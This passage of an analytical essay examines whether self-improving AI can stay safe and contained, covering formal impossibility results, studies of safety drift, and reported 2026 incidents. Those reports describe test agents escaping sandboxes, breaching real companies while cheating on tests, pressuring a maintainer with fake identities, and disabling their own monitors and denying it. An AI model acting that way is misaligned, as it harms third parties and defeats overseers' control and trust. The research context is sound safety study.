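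The parent can't prove this, even though it looks obvious. By Löb's theorem, a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself. If the parent could prove the principle for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

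The parent could trust a child with weaker axioms, but the child could trust only a grandchild with weaker axioms still. If the parent starts with three extra axioms, each stating that the system without it can be trusted, every generation has to give one up. The great-grandchild has none left and can't approve a successor.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that a machine rewriting its own code needs to establish that whatever it proves after the change will be true, but it can't establish this even about its reasoning before the change. Researchers at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) took the problem seriously because the first self-improving agent might be the last one that people design. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how to make that agent's reasoning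 about its future versions reliable.

There are several ways around the obstacle. Weaver suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's power of proof falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief designed to avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

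*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the more basic objection that AI's recent success has come from statistical learning, not logic. A proof about the outside world also depends on assumptions about how likely different worlds are, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions. This objection is stronger now that language models dominate the field. The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem for a Gödel machine, but it has little bearing on whether a retrained language model will still refuse harmful requests. Reasoning with probabilities removes the logical barrier, but developers still need evidence that the successor is safe.

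### What an automatic test can miss

In practice, a self-improving system usually gets that evidence from tests. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They prove that no gate can reach a decision on every possible update while accepting all real improvements and rejecting everything else.

The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the update's own code. The update works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate or keeping its code secret doesn't remove the limit, although secrecy makes a bad update harder to design.

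Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. It is also a worst-case result. A gate can avoid the problem by limiting the time each update has to complete its task, because an update that has to run the whole gate first will run out of time and fail.

But a time limit introduces another problem, even if the system isn't trying to trick the test. Suppose a system can do all ten of its tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. Each update then makes one task fast enough to count and breaks one that is still too slow, and the gate accepts the update because the measured score goes up. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5.

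Moser and colleagues built this example to show that such a decline is possible, so it doesn't show how common it is. The scores also measure ability, not safety, but safeguards could disappear in the same way if each update removed a little caution that the test didn't measure. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting the system with a longer time limit, which would reveal the decline in this example immediately. Their theorems don't apply to gates that consult people, so human review might help, though people could also miss the problem.

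### Safeguards that weakened

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for safety drift in working systems. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended and undesirable results. They tested agents that changed their memory, tools, model weights or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. Over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, the agent summarised what had worked and saved the lessons. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with the lessons included in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, another program spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise an agent's work on ordinary coding problems. The table shows how the two agents responded to harmful requests before and after these changes.

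| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither change involved any retraining. The remedy for memory was an instruction to treat the saved lessons as references and decide independently. Some of the original drop may have come from filling the prompt with advice on completing coding tasks, in which case removing the notes could reverse it fairly easily. The new workflow, which produced three answers and combined them, looked harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. The remedy was a safety reminder at the combining step.

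Retraining weakened safeguards too. Shao and colleagues tested models from two systems, one in which a model trained itself by solving coding problems it had invented, and another in which a model trained on planning tasks it had generated. Every model they tested became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They then repeated the first system's training for 200 steps, testing the model every 10 steps, and found that its safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

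A third system learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had previously failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which are designed to steal people's information. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave each agent a new request. In one case, the history suggested that patients liked reassurance, and the agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases with memory and in none without it. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

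Those histories were artificial, but a simulation with 100 rounds of customer service produced a similar failure. The agent behaved steadily until about round 50. It then gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten requests at each stage, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain. But the result shows that safety drift can be sudden, and that an occasional check might come too late.

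The tool results are harder to interpret as drift. Eight models created tools and reused them in 25 situations where security mattered, and they acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When six models were offered software with hidden malicious code, even the best refused only 7.3% of it. Asking that model to check for safety first raised its refusals to 69%. These agents were careless, but Shao and colleagues didn't compare them with earlier versions of themselves, so it isn't clear that they had become less cautious.

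The memory and workflow experiments are the strongest evidence because they give clear results before and after the change. They show that a system can lose safeguards while pursuing an ordinary goal, even if no one attacks it and it isn't trying to become less safe. Shao and colleagues' remedies took little effort and were mostly short instructions, so their limited success doesn't rule out better ones.

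### The argument that drift is inevitable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and claim that some systems are certain to lose their safeguards. They consider a society of AI agents that learn from one another, and argue that it can't have all three of these properties:

- **Continuous self-evolution:** the agents keep learning and adapting through their own interactions.
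- **Complete isolation:** they receive no human feedback or other outside corrections.
- **Safety invariance:** they stay reliable and aligned with human values throughout.

To make this precise, Wang and colleagues imagine an ideal system that produces every possible output as often as human values say it should. They measure safety by how far the real system is from this ideal, using a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If H(z) is how often the ideal system produces an output z, and P(z) is how often the real one does, then:

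*divergence = sum over all outputs z of H(z) · log(H(z) / P(z))*

The divergence is zero when the two systems behave identically, and large when the real system rarely produces something the ideal one produces often.

The argument then follows human values from one generation to the next. People's values influence the first generation through its training. That generation writes the text that trains the second, the second writes the text that trains the third, and so on. Since nothing else comes in, each generation can learn about human values only from the one before. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* applies to any chain of this kind:

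*information about human values in the next generation ≤ information about human values in this generation*

This is like copying a photocopy. If the first copy is missing a line of text, the second will be missing it too, however good the copier is.

So far the argument is sound, but Wang and colleagues also say that this information inevitably decreases. That doesn't follow, because ≤ allows it to stay the same. For example, a system could keep its original safety rules in a file that no update may change, and use them to filter its training data. It might apply the rules badly in new situations, but it wouldn't lose the information in the rules. One remedy Wang and colleagues propose is a filter with fixed rules. If people build that filter into the system at the start, it needs no further outside information, so the system can still be completely isolated.

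Wang and colleagues give a second argument that safety declines. A safe behaviour that the system rarely produces may not appear in the next round of training data, just as a rare expression can disappear when models learn from one another's text. They assume that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, whenever the data contains nothing like it. If a behaviour lost 10% of its remaining probability in each such round, about 12% of its original probability would be left after 20 rounds.

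This assumption is plausible, and Shao and colleagues' retraining experiments give it some support, since the models became less safe after training on data with nothing explicitly harmful in it. But other training might not weaken a refusal habit. The argument also starts with a system that rarely does something human values often require, so it better explains how a gap in safety could grow than how the gap first appears.

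Divergence is also a flawed measure of harm because it can be much higher for a harmless system than for a harmful one. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the ideal system gives each half the time. A system that gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time is repetitive but harmless, yet its divergence is about 1.61. Another system gives each good answer 45% of the time and a harmful answer the remaining 10%, and its divergence is only about 0.11.

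How much a system knows about human values doesn't determine whether it is safe. A con artist may know what a victim cares about and use that knowledge to cheat them. A system could also forget a great deal about human values and still refuse every dangerous request. The proof gives good reason to expect that a completely isolated system won't recover knowledge of human values once it has lost it, but it doesn't prove that the system must become harmful.

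Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the disorder, or entropy, of a closed system doesn't decrease. They treat safety as a low-entropy state that takes outside energy to maintain. This is only an analogy, and they apply it inconsistently, because one of their proposed remedies is to keep entropy higher among the agents so that the agents don't all start giving the same answers.

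### Evidence from agent societies

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this decline on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and selected examples from its logs. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and began writing its doctrines. In another, an agent started a thread about destroying human civilisation, and others later added details, some calling it a hypothetical or academic exercise. Other agents discussed a shorthand based on 256 logical symbols, which would have been hard for people to read.

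These examples show that agents can encourage one another's bad ideas, but they are weak evidence of safety drift. Wang and colleagues chose the examples without reporting how common such conversations were, and didn't compare any agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour. The religion may just have been role-play. When one agent posted what looked like a password for an OpenAI account, others joined in the joke but also sensibly warned against using the password and recommended replacing it.

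Moltbook wasn't clearly isolated either. Wang and colleagues treat the site as a closed society, but in another example they describe a poster as a user. This user urged AI systems to overthrow humanity, and an agent kept replying that this was "insightful architecture". The agent's reply was useless, but it didn't help the user pursue that goal.

Their experiment with two isolated systems is more informative. Both systems used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and ran for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions that trained another to answer them, and the system then used the results to update the questioner. In the second, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory, but the models didn't change.

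After each round, Wang and colleagues tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method for getting past a model's refusals. In the system that retrained its models, the average severity of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack also succeeded more often in later rounds. The system that relied on memory lost its resistance more slowly, but its accuracy fell more sharply on 817 questions about common misconceptions and other facts. Errors may have spread as the agents summarised one another's statements.

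This extends Shao and colleagues' findings to different systems, which makes safety drift less likely to be a quirk of one design. But a rise from 3.6 to 4.1 is modest, and the agents were already giving quite harmful responses under attack at the start. More importantly, Wang and colleagues didn't run the same systems with outside corrections, so their results can't show how much of the decline in safety was due to isolation. Some of it might have happened anyway as the agents retrained or filled their memories.

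### Isolation is different from containment

Containment limits what a system can affect outside, which doesn't require keeping corrections from coming in. The isolation that Wang and colleagues claim makes a system less safe does keep corrections out. If they are right, sealing a system off in that way could create the danger that containment is meant to prevent.

A system can therefore be contained without being isolated. Researchers could run it on computers with no internet connection, bring in new data every week, test its behaviour and retrain it when its safeguards weaken. It could not reach the outside world directly but would still receive information about human values. An agent that trains only on its own output is isolated, but it is not contained if it can send emails and spend money. Nobody corrects it, and its mistakes can affect other people.

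Most of the remedies Wang and colleagues propose depend on this difference. People could review some of the data before the agents learn from it, add outside information, or compare the current version with the original and restore an earlier one if the system has changed too much. None of these requires giving the system more power to act on the outside world. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep people involved in a contained system, not to think that safe containment is impossible.

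Containment is more demanding when a system changes itself. People have to see enough of the system's work to know what to correct, so they can't seal it and wait for inventions. They also have to keep up with its changes. Returning to an earlier version may remove useful improvements along with harmful changes, so frequent corrections could set the work back. If developers skip corrections to save time, the system may be cut off from human oversight in practice, even though people are technically in charge.

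Chan and colleagues worry that automation will make this supervision harder. If people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Developers could use other AI systems to help, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

They also argue that, without enough oversight, a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what its developers want, could "poison" the development of its successors through the code, training data or tests it produces for them. The problem could then remain even after the developers replaced the old system. By Omohundro's argument, such a system would have a motive to do this, because a successor with the same goals would help to achieve them.

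This is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental finding. Chan and colleagues also describe a 2026 breach involving OpenAI's agents, but it illustrates the separate risk of escaping containment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a closer but still limited comparison. Agents that fooled its fabrication detector could score well and become parents of later agents, so the loop could pass on their behaviour without any agent planning it.

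Deliberate corruption would require more skill, because the system would have to influence its successor's goals, avoid detection and ensure that the effect survived later training. Like its developers, it also couldn't be sure that a more capable system it designed would share its goals, so it might refuse to design one, like Good's selfish machine.

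## Whether containment can hold

If a system's own safeguards weaken, safety depends more on the container around it. Engineers can build a container for an ordinary program, test it and leave it unchanged. But a self-improving system will become more capable after the test, so its container has to hold against a version that didn't exist when engineers tested it.

Suppose a container has one flaw, which a skilled attacker would need 40 hours to find. A system with a time horizon of 10 hours will probably miss it, and the container will pass its test. But at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured, a later version would reach 40 hours in under nine months, and the same container would no longer be strong enough. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR doesn't measure skill at breaking out.

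Running many copies makes the test even less informative. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will find it. If that copy can leave a note for the others, they can all use the flaw.

The builders can improve the container too. They can inspect the container's design, which the system may not be able to see, and they decide when the next version of the system runs. But the system needs only one serious flaw to escape, so the builders have to close them all. It would therefore help a great deal to be able to tell in advance whether a program, however capable, will do harm.

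### The impossibility proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a procedure of this kind, which they call *Harm*.

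Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle it, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T that only calculates and can't affect anything outside the computer.
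3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T and, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops, because T is harmless and the harmful action comes after it.
5. Ask Harm whether HaltHarm will harm people. The answer also tells you whether T stops.

This works for every T and every input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

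For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, T runs forever and HaltHarm is harmless; otherwise, T eventually stops and HaltHarm harms people. To judge this program correctly, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, and likewise every other conjecture that someone could write into T.

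Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Judging what the machine will do in every situation is then at least as hard as judging what every program will do.

### What the proof leaves open

The reasoning about Harm is sound, but it rules out only a universal test that is always right. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as both stopping everything harmful and allowing everything harmless. Doing just one of these is easy. For example, a system that blocks everything will stop anything harmful.

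A more useful checker could give three answers: safe, harmful and "can't tell". Its operators would run only the programs it labeled safe. They would reject the Goldbach program, along with many harmless ones, and lose some useful work. But the proof sets no limit on how many harmful programs they could stop.

Operators can also restrict what they run. A time limit avoids the problem here much as it does for Moser and colleagues' gate, because a checker can run T in isolation until the time is up. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so limited. They may be right that a system simple enough to verify completely wouldn't be much use. But a system can use a general programming language and still have limits on its time, memory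 and connections. For example, a system that looks for new drugs may need to run many kinds of calculations, but it doesn't need to control the laboratory.

The proof also assumes that the program can carry out the harmful action, which physical barriers are meant to prevent. A computer without a network connection can do the same calculations, but it can't send anything to another computer. The proof even depends on isolation working, because it assumes that T can't harm anyone while cut off from the outside world.

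Alfonseca and colleagues object that a completely isolated superintelligence would be of little benefit, and that any communication with it could be risky. The worry is reasonable, but it is the same as Vinge's argument about the prisoner's helpful advice, and their proof adds nothing to it.

The proof also does not depend on the machine being intelligent. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can run any program, so by the same reasoning, laptops would be impossible to contain. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety.

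Even when no general method exists, people can sometimes settle a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the *busy beaver*, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote their paper, the best known program with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in about 47 million steps, but nobody had ruled out around 40 rivals. In 2024, an online collaboration ruled them out and proved that the record-holder was the busy beaver for its size. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether people could check a particular AI system, though a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated than a five-state program and might still be very hard to check.

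### Other formal limits

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists this proof as one of five reasons why complete control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting what a system will do and making sure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Containment requires less than that, just as guards can keep people in a prison without predicting what they will do all day.

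Haider's argument from *incompleteness* uses the order "Disobey this order", which no machine can consistently obey or disobey. The problem is with the order, which nobody has to give, and physical confinement works whether or not the system follows orders. *Indeterminacy* is the difficulty of turning moral values into rules, for instance when a self-driving car must put either its passengers or some pedestrians at risk. This difficulty matters when people decide what a system should do, but they can disconnect the system from a network without resolving it.

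*Unverifiability* comes from Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for a proof-based agent to trust its successor. Engineers who test a container from outside don't have that problem, because they aren't trying to prove that their own reasoning is sound. Haider's conclusion that assurances of safety can only be probabilistic is fair, but it also applies to bridges and aircraft.

The limit that bears most on self-improving systems is *incorrigibility*, the possibility that a system won't accept correction or shutdown. Haider describes work by Soares and colleagues on a system that is indifferent to whether people turn it off. Such a system wouldn't resist being turned off, but it also wouldn't give up anything to keep its off switch working. It would leave the switch out of its next version if that made the new version slightly faster. This flaw in one design doesn't prove that control is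 impossible, but it is a good reason to put the off switch where the system can't edit it.

Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and using monitoring and human oversight to keep the error rate low. But a low error rate can still lead to many breaches if there are enough runs. If containment failed in one run in 10,000, a company that did 140,000 runs could expect 14 breaches.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

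The most serious breach of 2026 came during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents in the tests at roughly 1,200.

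The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the breach didn't affect its customers' data.

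Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

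OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw unauthorised internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before that alert. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service with tighter controls. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt service was in place on 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day.

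After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and tightened its security. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They had to review more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think the agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. People may therefore struggle to reconstruct a breach without help from the kind of system that caused it.

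### Other breaches in testing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. At the remaining organisation, Claude compromised an application exposed to the internet.

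A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had left an internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The earliest breaches, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected anything either. The review started on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next. It is now increasing its monitoring and its checks on outside testing partners.

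The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but it had already compromised a real system. Anthropic finds these differences encouraging but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

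People can be part of a barrier, and a system might try to talk its way past them. In a handful of informal role-plays that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded some volunteers to let him out. The games are weak evidence about trained guards because he kept the conversations secret and the few participants were self-selected. A real agent tried something similar in July 2026, during tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

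AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

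On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so this wasn't an escape either. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor evaluations as they run.

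### September and October

OpenAI improved its security after July, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. During training on 20 September, an OpenAI research model was supposed to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool found nothing useful, the model found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot.

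This time OpenAI noticed quickly. An alert went out within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. But Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the run didn't stop automatically as planned. Someone had to stop it by hand, which took about two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm.

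OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

Two more incidents followed within a week, but neither was an escape. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor during a coding job and then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

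OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Clubic, both agents considered keeping the safeguards but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Either explanation is a problem for self-improving systems, because they improve by editing code. If the monitor is part of the code that a system may edit, the system can weaken it without trying to escape, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its fabrication detector.

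### Capable agents or bad engineering

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators of the July breach, told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle". Companies can strengthen their sandboxes, but their agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motivations, they will look for holes in the new defences. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

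The July agents' persistence supports her view. Most already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent exploited a flaw to copy a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common over a training run that contributed to the model.

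The other reading is that the test environments were badly set up and that good engineering would have contained the models. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The case is even clearer at AISI, where AISI itself had given the agents internet access.

OpenAI's July tests had obvious weaknesses too. The agents were working on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so many agents were probably stuck on problems that might have had no solution. OpenAI also left out protections it uses in its products. It later found in similar tests that ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

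OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is harder to accept at face value, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A new breach in September was a fairer test. The monitors caught it within minutes, but OpenAI still failed to stop it promptly.

However, bad configuration only partly explains what happened in July. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Good engineering can't rule out such flaws, but it can make sure that one flaw isn't enough to let an agent escape, for example by putting several independent barriers between the agent and the internet.

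On balance, the engineering explanation fits the breaches of 2026 better. In every case where agents reached outside systems, they used a connection that people had provided deliberately, left open by mistake or failed to secure. This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the most experienced organisations in the field, yet OpenAI had another breach two months after its earlier one, and more capable agents will be able to exploit smaller mistakes.

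OpenAI has since moved closer to physical isolation. On 23 October, it announced that it now trains its frontier models and runs most evaluations without live internet access. The models practise searching and browsing on a stored copy of part of the web. Anthropic has also cut off internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's systems still have some outside connections because researchers run and monitor the experiments remotely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that full isolation would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres. A sealed system is also less useful, so there will be pressure to reconnect it.

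OpenAI is also using its own agents to look for flaws in isolated copies of its infrastructure. Diario TI reports that the agents found ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels for communication. A barrier built for earlier models may not hold newer ones, so it is sensible to have each new model help test the container before it goes inside. But this depends on the agents reporting what they find, and on the container around the test being strong enough. Outside evaluators also warn that they haven't verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

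None of the 2026 breaches involved a system improving itself without people. People chose the tasks, started the runs and set up the training. The agents were trying to pass tests or finish assigned jobs, not to build better successors, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a self-improving system would try to do outside its container.

The July breach suggests how self-improvement could make containment harder. A self-improvement loop could reward getting around restrictions in every generation, as OpenAI's training sometimes did, unless its verifier also checks how a system got its score. People would also have less time to respond. OpenAI's eleven-day pause after the September breach was short compared with the months it takes to train a leading model, but a system that rewrites its own tools could go through many versions in eleven days.

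## Getting inventions out and checking them

A container that let nothing out would be safe but useless. David Chalmers made this point in 2010 about what he called the "leakproof singularity", in which people would run advanced AI in a simulated world that nothing could leave. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because people would have to observe the system to get anything from it, and what they observed would affect them.

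Chalmers thought that people would also have to stop information about themselves from getting in. A system that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade its observers to release it, even without talking to them, through its behavior alone. Today's language models don't meet this condition, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The condition would also keep out the corrections that a system needs if its safeguards drift. Chalmers expected a superintelligence to get out anyway if it wanted to. But he thought simulated worlds would give people time to study weaker systems and gradually open the barriers if those systems turned out well.

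Every useful container has an output channel, and its builders have to decide how much information to let through. Engineers measure this in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten bits can pick out one message from about a thousand. Naming one of the roughly 10³³ drug-like molecules takes about 110 bits. A page of English carries perhaps two thousand bits, which leaves far more room for persuasion. But a small output can still be dangerous, because 110 bits could also name a poison.

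### Narrowing the channel

The simplest way to restrict an AI's output is to build an oracle, which only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Its answers can range from a yes or no to a full design. This approach is slower, because people have to think of the questions and do all the building and testing themselves.

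An oracle could fail by giving answers that serve its own purposes. If its training rewards correct answers, for example, it might steer people towards easier questions or advise them to give it more computing power. Bostrom has suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This could catch a lie or mistake by one oracle, though not one that they all share. It also works poorly for inventions. Honest oracles should agree on whether a particular bridge will hold, but each might design a different bridge that would hold.

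Vinge had criticised Eric Drexler's earlier plan for confining superhuman machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that people use many separate AI services, each with a limited job, budget and deadline, instead of one general agent. One service might design circuits and another test them. AI development would work the same way, with some services proposing new algorithms and others training or evaluating models. The collection could therefore improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

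Each service delivers a finished piece of work, which people can inspect before they pass it on. But people give up the convenience, and perhaps the better ideas, of a system that understands the whole project. Dividing a project and combining the results is also slow, so people will be tempted to have an AI do it. A coordinator with access to every service would be much like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. The services also have to stay separate in practice, and OpenAI's test agents did not in July 2026.

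Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to a theory that a new drug will seriously harm 0.1% of patients, and a 10% probability to a theory that it will seriously harm 30%. Weighting each theory by its probability gives a risk of about 3.1%, roughly thirty times what the more likely theory implies by itself.

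People who use a Scientist AI give up a system that can act. It could suggest an experiment to help decide between two theories, but somebody else would have to run it. It isn't clear that training can produce such a capable system without also giving it goals. No computer could consider every possible theory, so an answer could be badly wrong if the system left out the one that mattered. A user could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result.

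### Control and creativity

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a more general difficulty in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which is about systems that keep producing new things without a fixed end point, as Ray hoped Tierra would. Such systems are valuable because they come up with things their designers didn't foresee, which also makes them hard to control. Rules strict enough to prevent every unpleasant surprise would probably prevent many useful ones too.

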